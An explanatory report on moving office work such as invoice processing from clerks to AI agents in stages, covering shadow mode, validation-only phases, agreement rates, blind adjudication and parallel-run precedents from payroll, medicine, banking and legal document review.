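# Handing office work from people to AI agents in stages: shadow mode, validation-only phases and the average-human benchmark

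## What is a staged handover of office work?

In a staged handover, an organisation moves office work from people to an AI agent step by step, deciding at each step how much the agent may do on its own. The work is usually a stream of similar cases, such as invoices, support requests or insurance claims. At first, people handle every case. Then people and the agent work on the same cases, and somebody has to decide whose result counts. In the last stage, if the organisation goes that far, the agent completes cases that no person looks at.

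In this report, an agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. According to the National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace*, a chatbot responds to a prompt, while an agent can coordinate actions across business functions and run a decision process from start to finish. For example, an agent handling an invoice might read the scan, find the matching purchase order, confirm that the goods arrived, compare the amounts, and then release the payment or write to the supplier.

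Companies have long automated steps like these with fixed rules, such as paying an invoice if the amount matches the order and otherwise sending it to a clerk. Such a program treats the same input the same way every time. When something unforeseen appears, such as a redesigned screen, it tends to halt or repeat one mistake on every case of the same type, so whoever finds the mistake once can usually trace the rest. An agent, by contrast, will produce a plausible answer to nearly anything, including a page it has misread, and may treat two near-identical invoices differently. A slip in an early step also spreads into later ones. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time and nothing catches a slip, all ten go right only about 90% of the time. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe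 a customer support agent used at their company, T-Tech, and name this spread of small errors as one reason such agents are hard to deploy.

Makers of agent software draw the contrast more sharply. Airia's *Don’t Launch Agents. Graduate Them* (2026) calls ordinary software features deterministic and agents probabilistic. Scott's *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake*, written for the software company Workday, adds that an AI system can drift as products, laws and data change around it. Both companies have a commercial interest in this contrast, and fixed-rule software can also fail badly, as in the payroll cases described later. Still, test cases cover less of what an agent might do than of what a fixed program might do, so an office has to watch the agent on real work before relying on it.

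### The invoice office

A hypothetical office receives 10,000 invoices a month and approves or rejects each one. The error rate, the share of invoices decided wrongly, is 5% for people and 4% for the agent. People would get 500 invoices wrong a month, and the agent 400. To measure these rates, the office needs to know the right answers, which it doesn't have readily available.

It does have the human record, the stored results of people's work, so it can measure the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the agent's result matches that record. Suppose the agent and the clerks make errors independently, so that the agent is no more likely to be wrong on an invoice that a clerk got wrong than on any other. Then both are right on 9,120 invoices and both are wrong on 20. Each invoice has only two possible answers, so two wrong answers match, and the agreement rate is 91.4%. Of the 860 disagreements,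 the agent is right in 480 and the clerks are right in 380.

An office that treated its human records as correct would count all 860 disagreements as agent errors, an error rate of 8.6%, and would conclude that the agent does worse than its staff. The agreement rate can also change even if both error rates stay the same. If all 400 of the agent's errors fell among the 500 invoices that people get wrong, agreement would rise to 99%.

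Coverage is the share of cases the agent finishes without a person. If it completes 6,000 of 10,000 invoices alone, coverage is 60%. The error rate on those 6,000 may be quite different from 4%, because the agent will probably have kept the easier ones. A gate is a condition, set in advance, that the agent must meet to move to the next stage. For example, the office might set a limit of 50 errors in 1,000 invoices before it sees any results. A senior clerk would then decide those invoices again without knowing who handled them first, and the agent would advance only if it had stayed within the limit.

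### The stages in order

The full sequence has six stages, though few organisations go through all of them.

| Stage | Who produces | Who checks | Whose result takes effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | People | Colleagues, if anyone | People's | The human record; people's error rate, if someone re-examines a sample |
| Shadow mode | People and agent, separately | Nobody during the work; the office compares results afterwards | People's | Agreement rate on live cases |
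| Agent checks people | People | Agent | People's, after they consider the agent's objections | Human errors found; false alarms |
| People check the agent | Agent | People | The agent's, once a person has approved or corrected it | Rates of acceptance and correction |
| Selective automation | Agent; people for the cases it hands over | People, on samples of the agent's finished cases | The agent's above a confidence threshold, people's below it | Coverage; error rate of the finished cases, if someone samples them |
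| Unattended operation | Agent | People, on samples only | The agent's | Samples, complaints, later corrections |

The period when people still work alone counts as a stage because the office can use it to measure its own error rate. Without that figure, it cannot tell whether a 4% error rate is good. At T-Tech, Borovkov and colleagues also used this period to collect training data. They recorded the operators' screens, clicks and messages, typically for a week or at least one business cycle, and trained the model to predict the operator's next action.

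In shadow mode, the agent receives live cases and the office records its results, but only the people's results take effect. Running the agent takes effort, but its mistakes do no harm. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan. It reveals, among other things, missing data, fragile links between systems, and corrections that employees had been making unnoticed. It cannot show how others would respond to the agent's work, such as a supplier receiving a rejection letter, because that work is never sent.

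The next two stages are validation-only phases, in which one side produces and the other only checks. When the agent checks people, clerks decide each invoice as before and the agent objects where it would have decided differently. On the figures above, it would object 860 times a month and be right 480 times. Unlike in shadow mode, a person reviews each disagreement while the case is still open. The 20 invoices that both sides get wrong go undetected because the agent doesn't object to them. None of the published schemes below includes this stage. The closest is an "invoice exception report", which *The Integrator Advantage* lists among the uses worth piloting.

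Then the roles reverse, and people check the agent. This produces a different kind of evidence, because the clerk now sees the agent's answer before forming a view. At T-Tech, operators accepted 91.7% of the agent's proposals to transfer a chat but only 50.8% of the messages it drafted to customers. Neither figure converts directly into an error rate. Borovkov and colleagues analysed 9,370 rejections and attributed 37.2% of them to operators' preferences or optional steps. Accepted proposals can also contain errors, because a hurried operator may approve them without checking properly.

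Under selective automation, the agent finishes the cases in which its confidence passes a threshold and hands the rest to people. T-Tech's agent handled 45% of customer sessions this way. Invoices above the threshold are already processed unattended, meaning that results take effect without a person seeing each one. The final stage extends this to all cases.

Once the agent has come through the period in which a person approves every action, the office has less evidence of its mistakes, and that evidence is skewed. A supplier will complain if the agent rejects a valid invoice but may keep quiet if the office pays twice, so complaints undercount wrong approvals. Scott recommends spot checks on a random sample at this stage, and the office may have nothing else to rely on.

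An agent can also be moved back to an earlier stage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer systems, proposes returning an agent to shadow mode when its unsupported actions increase or when the coverage of the monitoring data changes. T-Tech returns only the affected type of case to human approval and leaves the others automated.

### Where the stages come from

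The oldest ancestor of the staged handover is parallel running, in which the old and new processes do the same work for a period and staff reconcile the results. It became a standard way to replace payroll and accounting systems, where a wrong figure can leave somebody unpaid. Computers took over some of this work as early as 1954, when the British catering firm Lyons began producing its bakery payroll on its LEO computer. A company note in the Centre for Computing History's *L1 Payroll Cost Comparison* put the saving from moving the payroll for all 21,000 employees onto LEO at the equivalent of 59 clerks.

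Time magazine reported that Pennsylvania, one of the first American states to pay its staff by computer, put the machine into operation too quickly. It issued wildly inaccurate cheques and left employees without pay just before Christmas, and the department handed the job back to clerks. Canada's federal government repeated the mistake on a larger scale with its Phoenix pay system. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* found that the responsible department had not tested the system completely and that executives had cancelled a pilot that would have assessed whether it was ready. According to iNFOnews' *Auditor general to study the modernization of the federal pay system*, a senior official put the cost of fixing its problems at more than $5 billion. The government is now paying to run two payroll platforms at once, and it plans to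 set gates, or conditions that departments must meet before they switch, including a smaller backlog of unprocessed payments.

Shadow mode became publicly known through cars. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported Tesla's announcement that its cars would run self-driving software in "shadow mode" to gather data on when the software might have avoided or caused accidents if it had been in control. Automotive Testing Technology International quoted a later letter from the company describing features that run in the background without moving the vehicle's controls, so that they can be compared with how drivers actually drive. The ordinary driver was thus the benchmark from early on, much as the average clerk is in an office.

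Hospitals arrived at the same design and call it a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define it as building an AI system into the clinic's working systems without affecting patient care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On cases held back from the original data, its AUC was 0.90. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random obstructed kidney above a random healthy one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.) On new patients in the silent trial, the AUC was 0.50, and at the chosen cut-off the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The clinicians were unaware of the predictions and did not act on them, so no child was harmed. Much of the problem was the file format. Once the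 team saved the new images in the same format as the old ones, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

### One ladder, many names

Published schemes for agents divide the handover into stages differently. T-Tech's scheme has three main phases, which Borovkov and colleagues call logging, copilot and selective automation. It skips shadow mode. The team tested the model against recorded sessions and then gave it directly to operators, who had to approve any step that affected the customer or the company. There is a calibration period between copilot and full automation, in which the agent acts during the session but a person reviews the step that closes it.

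GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for automated workflows on software projects, defines its stages by what the agent's changes can affect. The workflow first only reports, then previews its proposed changes, then makes real changes to a harmless copy, and finally writes to the live system. *CAGE-1* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in companies, defines its levels by what the agent is permitted to do. They run from 0, where the agent is confined to a sandbox, through 2, where it prepares actions for human approval, to 4, where it executes approved workflows under continuous monitoring. *CAGE-1* advises most companies to begin at levels 1 and 2. Of the three schemes, only T-Tech's has measured results from live work; the other two are advice.

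The terms for these stages are also used inconsistently. McCradden and colleagues use "shadow evaluation" as another name for the silent trial, in which the system affects nothing, but GitHub uses it for a test that makes real changes to a substitute target. Lishchynska (2026), in *AI Silent Mode*, uses "silent mode" for an agent whose every external action needs a person's approval, so people see everything it proposes to do. "Validation" is the most ambiguous term. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of language models in companies, uses "human validation protocols" to mean that people check the AI. In the Government of Canada's *Final Assurance Report Audit of Payroll Validation*, validation means confirming that a pay system gives similar results after a change of database. A manager who announces a "validation-only phase" may mean that the agent will check the clerks or that the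 clerks will check the agent. This determines whose results take effect, so the manager always needs to state who is checking whom.

### What an office must know before each step

*READY or Not* (2026) is a framework for judging whether an agent is fit for a particular workflow. It covers whether the people and the agent together reach the reliability the work requires, how much human oversight that takes, and what it costs. How much of this the invoice office needs to know depends on the stage. It can enter shadow mode knowing very little, because the agent's decisions don't affect anyone. Before the agent finishes any invoice alone, the office needs an error rate for the specific invoices the agent will finish, not an average over all invoices.

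An office needs to know the most before it removes the last human check. By then the alternative is an agent whose work a person checks, rather than people working alone with 500 wrong invoices a month. Removing the check lets through whatever errors that person was catching, and the office also loses its steadiest source of evidence. An error rate of 4% for the agent against 5% for people therefore does not settle whether to remove the check, even if both figures are right, and a real office starts out knowing neither.

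## How does shadow mode work?

Shadow mode lets the invoice office see for the first time how the agent handles the office's own invoices, before the agent's mistakes can do harm. This works only if the agent can't send emails, which could pass its mistakes on to suppliers, or see the clerk's decisions, which would make its agreement with the clerk worthless as evidence.

### Setting up the run

The office starts by copying each live invoice to the agent as it arrives. The copy should contain everything the clerk has at that moment, such as the scan, the purchase order and the delivery note, and nothing added later. Old cases are easier to get but may be tidier than live work. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, which treats shadow mode as a formal stage of hospital projects, notes that live data reflect the true mix of easy and hard cases, as well as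 variations in image capture that old training data may miss. In an office, this might mean receipts photographed at an angle, or a supplier who puts two invoices in one file.

Next, the office blocks or simulates every action that has an effect. Taking away the agent's permission to write is the safest method, but an agent often needs a reply before it can continue. If it asks the accounting system to schedule a payment and gets an error message, it may spend the rest of the case trying to fix the error. A simulated system avoids this by recording the request and returning the reply the real system would normally give. Some actions that look like reading also have effects. Opening a message may mark it as read, and opening a case may lock it so the clerk can't work on it.

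The agent's output must also stay hidden from the people doing the work. In a chest X-ray project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's output, and the team reviewed it only afterwards. This removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Hiding the output also protects the measurement, because once a clerk has seen the agent's answer, the clerk's own answer is no longer independent, and the agreement rate can rise without either side improving.

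The office then keeps the same version of the agent for the whole run, including the underlying model, its written instructions and its tools. Otherwise the results from March and May may describe two different agents. A supplier can change a rented model without the office doing anything, so the office should ask for a fixed version and record the version number with every case. If the office has to repair something, it needs fresh cases to test the repair. Kwong and colleagues did this with their kidney model. Besides the change of file format, they found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed. After correcting for these problems, they tested the model on two further independent sets of silent-trial data, and the improvement held.

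For each invoice, the log should hold the agent's answer, the actions it attempted, the data it received and the time. GitHub advises saving a prediction when the agent makes it instead of reconstructing it later from logs. Rerunning the agent isn't a substitute, since its answer may change. The office also records the clerk's decision and any later correction, including who made the correction and whether they made it by hand. GitHub warns against treating every later edit as the truth. For example, if a script closes all invoices after 60 days, those closures could look like human approvals.

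Finally, the office matches the two results by invoice number. It needs to decide beforehand whether to use the clerk's first or final decision, and whether two approvals for slightly different amounts count as agreement. It also needs a rule for invoices the agent fails to finish. If the agent doesn't finish 300 of the 10,000 invoices and the office drops them, the agreement rate covers only the other 9,700, which are probably easier. Matching shows where the agent and the clerks differ, but finding out who was right takes adjudication, in which a more expert person decides the case again without knowing who produced which result.

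### Previewing a change and making one

In what GitHub calls staged mode, the agent's actions are blocked and replaced with descriptions of what it would have done. GitHub considers this sufficient when the main risk is a bad decision, because a person can read the proposed changes and judge whether they make sense. When the risk lies in carrying out the change, GitHub recommends shadow evaluation, which is a test on a harmless copy.

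Suppose the agent proposes to pay an invoice, and the preview shows the right supplier and amount. The decision is correct, but the payment could still go wrong. Two copies of the agent might pay the same invoice, or the agent might lack permission to post to that ledger. The office can find such faults by connecting the agent to a test copy of the accounting system and inspecting the entries it creates. GitHub's examples include simultaneous changes, duplicate handling, and permissions that cross from one project to another.

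GitHub also advises keeping the test copy small and disposable, and treating the live system and later trusted human actions as authoritative. If staff start correcting the test ledger by hand and consulting it for answers, the office will have two sets of books. The invoice office would probably use previews throughout the shadow run and add the test copy for a shorter period before letting the agent change anything real.

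### When the record already contains the answer

Leakage occurs when a test includes information that would not be available in real use. In shadow mode, the most direct form is the agent reading the human's answer. If the office copies an invoice record to the agent at the end of the day, the record may already contain the approver's name, a payment date, or a note such as "checked with warehouse, fine to pay".

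If the agent can see the clerk's decision, its agreement rate can rise while its accuracy falls, and an office that measures only agreement would think the agent had improved. Suppose the clerk's decision is visible on 2,000 of the 10,000 invoices, and the agent simply repeats it. Agreement is then 100% on those invoices and stays at 91.4% on the other 8,000, so the overall agreement rate rises to 93.1%. But the agent now copies the clerks' 5% error rate on the 2,000 invoices, making 100 errors instead of 80, and its overall error rate rises from 4% to 4.2%.

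Less direct clues are easier to overlook. Clerks might move doubtful invoices to a separate queue, for example, and the agent could infer their decision from the queue's name. An agent that searches for similar past cases might retrieve the finished version of the invoice it is handling. If the office trained the agent on records that include the test period, it may already have learned some of the answers.

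The surest protection is to save each invoice when it arrives and let the agent see and search only that saved version. The office can also compare how often the agent and the clerk agree on invoices the agent handled first and on those the clerk handled first. If agreement is clearly higher when the clerk went first, leakage is a likely cause, although the office should check that the two groups of invoices are equally difficult.

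### Mistakes that lead to other mistakes

So far, we have treated each invoice as a single decision. To reach that decision, the agent reads the scan, finds the order and compares the amounts. It can do all of this itself in shadow mode because these steps don't change any records. If it picks the wrong order, it will compare the wrong amounts, and the mistake will probably show in its final answer.

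Shadow mode becomes difficult when an action changes what happens next. Suppose the agent would write to the supplier to ask for a missing order number, but the clerk phones the warehouse. The office then has only the warehouse's answer. The agent can continue from there, but it is then working on a situation the clerk created, so the office never finds out what the agent would have done after its own letter.

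Researchers in imitation learning, the field that trains machines to copy an expert's actions, have studied this problem mathematically. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If a learner has a chance ε of making a mistake in the situations the expert encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average when it acts on its own for T steps. A mistake may put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where its training helps little and the next mistake is more likely.

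For example, an agent might process 1,000 invoices with ten steps each and go wrong on 1% of steps when every earlier step is right. If the office puts the agent back on the clerk's path after every step, it will count about 100 wrong steps. In the worst case, an agent acting alone gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that a step is wrong then rises from 1% at the first step to 9.6% at the tenth, for a total of about 534 wrong steps.

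With 20 steps per invoice, the office would count 200 wrong steps on the clerk's path, twice as many as before. The agent acting alone would take about 1,973 wrong steps, nearly four times as many as before. This reflects the square in T²ε, which raises the upper limit on the agent's wrong steps from 1,000 to 4,000.

Real work is often more forgiving. A clerk who opens the wrong order can usually close it again, and so can a good agent. Ross and colleagues show that if a single wrong action adds at most u mistakes when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the learner adds at most uTε mistakes in total, which grows in proportion to the number of steps. If u is 2, the limit for the 1,000 ten-step invoices is 200 wrong steps. But ε is now the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches, and shadow mode can't measure that once the agent's actions would have changed the situation.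 Some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account, are also hard to undo.

Ross and colleagues propose a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's work. Then it acts, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner trains again on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions to keep a poor learner from straying too far. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), the main advantage is that the expert teaches the learner how to recover from past mistakes. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

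DAgger requires the learner to act, which shadow mode doesn't allow. An office can collect this kind of example in a simulated system, or later, when people check the agent and correct it where it went wrong. T-Tech uses people's corrections.

### Replaying steps or running whole cases

An office with recordings of its clerks' work can test the agent in two ways. In step-by-step replay, the office shows the agent a recorded situation, asks for the next action, and compares the answer with what the clerk did. It then moves to the next recorded situation, whatever the agent answered. In an end-to-end run, the agent works through a whole case in a sandbox, a closed copy of the office's systems, where its own actions determine what happens next.

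Replay is common in research on agents that operate screens. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes a test in which the agent also receives a history reconstructed from the recorded path. This history can help the agent. By the sixth step, it has seen five human choices, and if the fifth was to open the rejection form, that choice largely reveals the decision.

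Replay can also count correct actions as mistakes, because there may be several good ways to continue and the record contains only the one the clerk chose. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this partial verifiability in *GUI-Libra*. A match reliably shows that the action was right, but a mismatch is ambiguous. Suppose an agent matches the clerk on 90% of steps and takes a different but valid action on another 8%. Only 2% of its steps are wrong, so if mistakes are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 82% of the time. An office that counted every mismatch as a mistake would estimate 35%.

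Yang and colleagues combine this ambiguity with the problem of unfamiliar situations in a single formula. The agent's chance of completing the task is at least

1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

where H is the number of steps, M is the share of steps that match the record, and η is the share where the agent takes another valid action. C measures how far the agent departs from the recorded situations. It is the largest ratio between how often the agent is in some situation at a given step and how often that situation appears in the records. In the example, 1 − M − η is 2%. With ten steps, C only has to reach 5 for the guarantee to fall to zero. The agent might still do well, but the replay score can no longer show it. If the agent reaches a situation that isn't in the records at all, the formula doesn't apply.

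One improvement is to record several people doing the same task. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of agents that use mobile phones, merges several valid human paths into a network of situations. The agent succeeds if its actions follow the network to the end and it declares the task finished. It can therefore pass with more than one solution, but a good path that nobody recorded still counts as a failure.

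An end-to-end run avoids the problem by judging the agent's final result. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) argues that testing long tasks requires an environment that responds to the agent's actions. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same model consistently scored higher in live environments than in replay. It attributes the difference to the agent's ability to recover from mistakes in a live environment, whereas a single failed step in replay fails the whole task. Replay can therefore underestimate an agent as well as overestimate it, so an office can't correct a replay score by subtracting a few points.

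The sandbox has limits too, because its suppliers are invented. A simulated supplier who always replies promptly with the missing order number makes the agent's job too easy. The two methods work best together, with shadow mode supplying real invoices and the sandbox showing what follows from the agent's own actions. Even then, the office has measured only the quality of the work, not its eventual effect. *AI as an intervention*, a paper about medicine, recommends that a silent trial measure something closely related to the outcome that matters, and leaves the effect on patients to later studies in which the AI is actually used. Similarly, the invoice office can count wrong approvals in shadow mode, but it can't find out whether suppliers complain less until the agent's decisions are put into effect.

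### How long the run should last

The run has to last long enough to cover the office's ordinary work cycle. For invoices, this includes the end of a month and preferably the end of a quarter, when suppliers may hurry to send bills and managers may press for approvals. Catching rare problems will usually take longer.

Suppose an office handles 10,000 invoices a month, and one in 10,000 is of a type that causes trouble, such as a credit note in a foreign currency. The office receives one of these a month on average, but there is a 37% chance that a given month brings none. Over three months, the chance of seeing none falls to 5%, but the office will still have seen only about three, which is far too few to estimate an error rate. A sample-size calculation is needed to work out how many would be enough.

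Volume doesn't help with events tied to the calendar, because even an office with 100,000 invoices a month has only one year-end. The office can run last December's invoices through the agent, but those records already contain the clerks' decisions, so the risk of leakage is high. It can also construct difficult cases. The orthopaedic guide requires teams to document tests with deliberately difficult inputs, such as images badly distorted by metal implants, before moving to the next stage.

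American bank regulation has an unusually precise rule about how long a parallel run must last. Banks must hold capital, a cushion of their own funds, in proportion to the riskiness of their assets. Under the "advanced approaches", the largest banks calculate this risk partly with their own models. An interagency statement archived by the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, dates the rule to April 2008. Before relying on the new calculation, a bank must complete a "satisfactory parallel run".

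The current text of *Qualification process* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires the run to last at least four consecutive calendar quarters. Throughout the run, the bank must meet the qualification requirements to its regulator's satisfaction and report its capital ratios every quarter. The standard method still determines how much capital the bank needs, just as the clerks' decisions still count in shadow mode. The bank first needs a board-approved plan with measurable milestones and an assessment of its own shortcomings. It normally submits this plan to the regulator at least 60 days before the run begins.

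To pass, the bank must complete the four quarters, and the regulator must also find that it fully complies with the requirements and has an adequate process for continuing to do so. The Federal Reserve's *Advanced Approaches Capital Framework Implementation* sets out the same conditions for the banking organisations it supervises. The invoice office could copy most of this, including an outside judge and a plan for monitoring after the run.

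The rule may not last much longer. In March 2026, regulators proposed replacing the advanced approaches with standardised methods, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The parallel run would presumably be dropped too. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision expected a final vote on the new capital rules by the end of the year. The proposal concerns how banks should measure risk, not the merits of parallel running.

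A year-long shadow run is harder to manage with an AI agent than with a bank's risk model. The office has to keep the same version of the agent throughout, and by the end of the year the supplier may have withdrawn it or released a much better one. A reasonable compromise would be a run of three or four months that includes a quarter-end. Clerks would still handle the year-end invoices until the agent had worked alongside them through one December.

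Medicine has more experience of testing AI silently, but less agreement on how to do it. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) found in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* that this phase had received less attention than model development or formal clinical studies. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes huge variations in how teams ran the trials and measured success. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary, says the review included 75 of 891 articles, and that the studies commonly reported technical measures such as AUC but often neglected how people would work with the tool. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests a gap that an office could easily repeat by reporting an agreement rate without asking the clerks what they would need from the agent.

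Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, similarly says that methods for silent testing vary and are not yet standardised. It also cites Tikhomirov and colleagues' finding that health care has no formal guidance for this phase. Hospitals therefore have no common equivalent of the banks' four quarters, and a silent trial reported as successful may have lasted almost any length of time.

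## How is agent output checked against human records?

After a shadow run, the invoice office can calculate the agreement rate, but that rate doesn't show how accurate the agent is. Suppose people decide 95% of yes-or-no cases correctly. A perfect agent would agree with them on those cases and disagree on the rest, so its agreement rate would be 95%. An agent that copied every human decision, including the mistakes, would reach 100%. An office that required 97% agreement would therefore reject the perfect agent and accept the one that copied the mistakes.

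The agent's error rate can't be calculated from the agreement rate and the human error rate alone, because agreement includes shared mistakes as well as shared correct answers. Suppose the agent agrees with the human records on 93% of cases, and people are wrong on 5%. If the agent gets all of those 5% right, its own error rate is 2%. If it repeats every human mistake, its error rate is 12%.

### Deciding who was right

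So far, the example has assumed that the agent and the clerks make mistakes independently, which leaves only 20 invoices that both got wrong. Real offices should expect more of these shared errors, because a smudged total can mislead both a person and a machine. Suppose there are 100 instead of 20.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks right | 9,200 | 300 | 9,500 |
| Clerks wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
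| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The agent and the clerks disagree on 700 invoices and agree on 9,300, including 100 that both got wrong. A senior clerk reviews the 700 and finds that the agent was right on 400 and the clerks on 300, so the clerks made 100 more mistakes than the agent. The mistakes that both made don't change this difference, because they add the same number to each total.

Both reported error rates are too low. The office has found 400 of the clerks' 500 errors and 300 of the agent's 400, so it would report 4% and 3% instead of 5% and 4%. If the gate set a limit of 3.5% on the agent's own error rate, the agent would pass when it should fail.

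The office can correct for this by checking a random sample of the agreed invoices. If the senior clerk also decides 930 of the 9,300, about 10 should turn out to be wrong. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 100 shared errors, which the office adds to both the agent's and the human error counts. The senior clerk has then decided 1,630 invoices instead of 10,000. The estimate is rough, since another sample might easily contain 6 errors or 14. A larger sample would make it more precise. The sample has to be random because if the senior clerk picked out invoices that looked suspicious, the office would overestimate the total.

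Adjudication has to be blind, because the senior clerk may otherwise favour colleagues or the machine. Removing names does not hide the source if the agent always writes in full sentences and the clerks use abbreviations. The safest method is to give the senior clerk only the original documents and ask for a fresh decision. Disputed and agreed invoices should also be mixed together so that the senior clerk cannot tell which are which. Senior clerks make mistakes too, so a second one should decide some of the same invoices.

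*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used a similar check on its own methods. After language models had screened papers for inclusion, an engineer who couldn't see their decisions screened a random sample of 322 titles and abstracts. The sample was random, so it included decisions that nobody had questioned. Of the 53 papers the engineer would have kept, the models had excluded 2, or 3.8%. The engineer and the review's author then settled their disagreements by discussion, but this step wasn't blind because the author had also reviewed the models' decisions.

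### Agreement by chance

Suppose the clerks reject 1,000 of the 10,000 invoices. A program that approved everything without reading it would agree with them on 90%, only three points less than the agent. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sides would match if each kept its present share of approvals and rejections but assigned them at random. If the agent and the human records each reject 1,000 of 10,000 invoices, both would approve the same invoice 81% of the time and reject the same one 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. With an observed agreement of 93%, kappa is (93 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.61. A program that approves everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

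The gap between two tasks can also be smaller in kappa than in raw agreement. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, the engineer and the models agreed on 91.4% of titles and abstracts but only 80.1% of full papers. Kappa fell less, from 0.78 to 0.69, because less agreement was expected by chance on the full papers. Working back through the formula gives chance agreement of about 61% for the abstracts and 36% for the full papers.

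Kappa corrects for matches that happen by chance but not for mistakes in the human record, so an agent that matches the record exactly, errors included, has a kappa of 1.

### What legal document review has shown

Lawyers have been measuring these problems for longer than most professions. In American lawsuits and government investigations, companies must hand over documents relevant to a request, and reviewers traditionally read each document and mark it relevant or not. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) studied a review that the telecoms company Verizon had carried out for the US Department of Justice. The review involved 225 lawyers, covered about 1.6 million items and cost $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers judged a random sample of 5,000 of the documents again, without knowing the original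 decisions.

The two teams agreed with the original review on 76% and 72% of the documents, and with each other on 70%, with a kappa of only 0.24. Two commercial computer systems agreed with the original review more often, on 83% and 84%.

Raw agreement is misleading here because the original lawyers had marked fewer than 10% of the documents relevant, so a program that marked nothing relevant would have agreed with them on about 90%. The systems also did better than the human teams on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Calculated from the counts Roitblat and colleagues published, kappa is 0.25 and 0.29 for the systems and 0.16 and 0.15 for the teams. The systems therefore reproduced the original decisions at least as well as a fresh human review did, although one system had drawn partly on the teams' adjudicated results. An office can copy this design by having a second clerk redo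 a sample of invoices. If the two clerks agree on only 91% of the sample, an agent that agrees with the first clerk on 93% is doing well.

None of this shows who was right. A senior Verizon lawyer who co-wrote the study adjudicated the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed, but nobody re-examined the 3,513 on which they agreed. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) used these results to show how much a score depends on the judgments it is measured against. They calculated recall, the share of relevant documents a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of a reviewer's chosen documents that are relevant.

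| Reference | Team A recall | Team A precision | Team B recall | Team B precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicated results | 77.1% | 60.9% | 83.6% | 55.5% |
| Original review | 48.8% | 19.7% | 52.9% | 18.3% |

Each team's decisions are the same in both rows. The adjudicated results overstate both teams' performance, because any mistake they shared counts as correct. Still, Team B has higher recall and Team A has higher precision with either reference. A comparison between two reviewers can remain valid even when a poor reference makes their individual scores almost meaningless.

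Grossman and Cormack also compared manual review with software-assisted review, using a 2009 research exercise based on emails from the energy company Enron. Across five mock requests, the software-assisted teams had an average recall of 76.7%, against 59.3% for manual reviewers. Their average precision was 84.7%, against 31.7%. Only the difference in precision was statistically significant. People on the software-assisted teams read an average of just 1.9% of the collection.

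This is good evidence that software-assisted review can beat manual review, but weaker evidence that it usually does. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven participating teams because they expected those two to do well, and Cormack had worked on one of them. His team handled four of the five requests, and people read every document it selected. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well software works alone.

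Another weakness of the exercise was that a senior lawyer ruled on the manual reviewers' decisions only when a team disagreed and appealed. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that mistakes made by both sides, much like the 100 shared errors in the invoice office, probably went unappealed and raised both sides' scores without favouring either. They also noticed a few reviewer mistakes that the software-assisted teams had not appealed, which favoured manual review.

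Grossman and Cormack read 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed in two of the requests, to find out why. They judged 65% of the misses to be plain errors. For example, a reviewer handling a request about document destruction passed over an email whose author planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Another 31% came from a different reading of the request, and only 4% were truly debatable. These figures rest on the pair's own judgement, but the categories are useful because an office can fix differences of interpretation by rewriting its rules, while plain errors need a different remedy. The adjudicator should therefore note the reason for each disagreement.

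Keeling's *Results Are In* describes how the law firm Redgrave tested aiR, a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity. The account appears on Relativity's own website. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the AI found 88% of the relevant documents in a set of 45,004, while a 24-person team using an older machine-learning tool found 64%.

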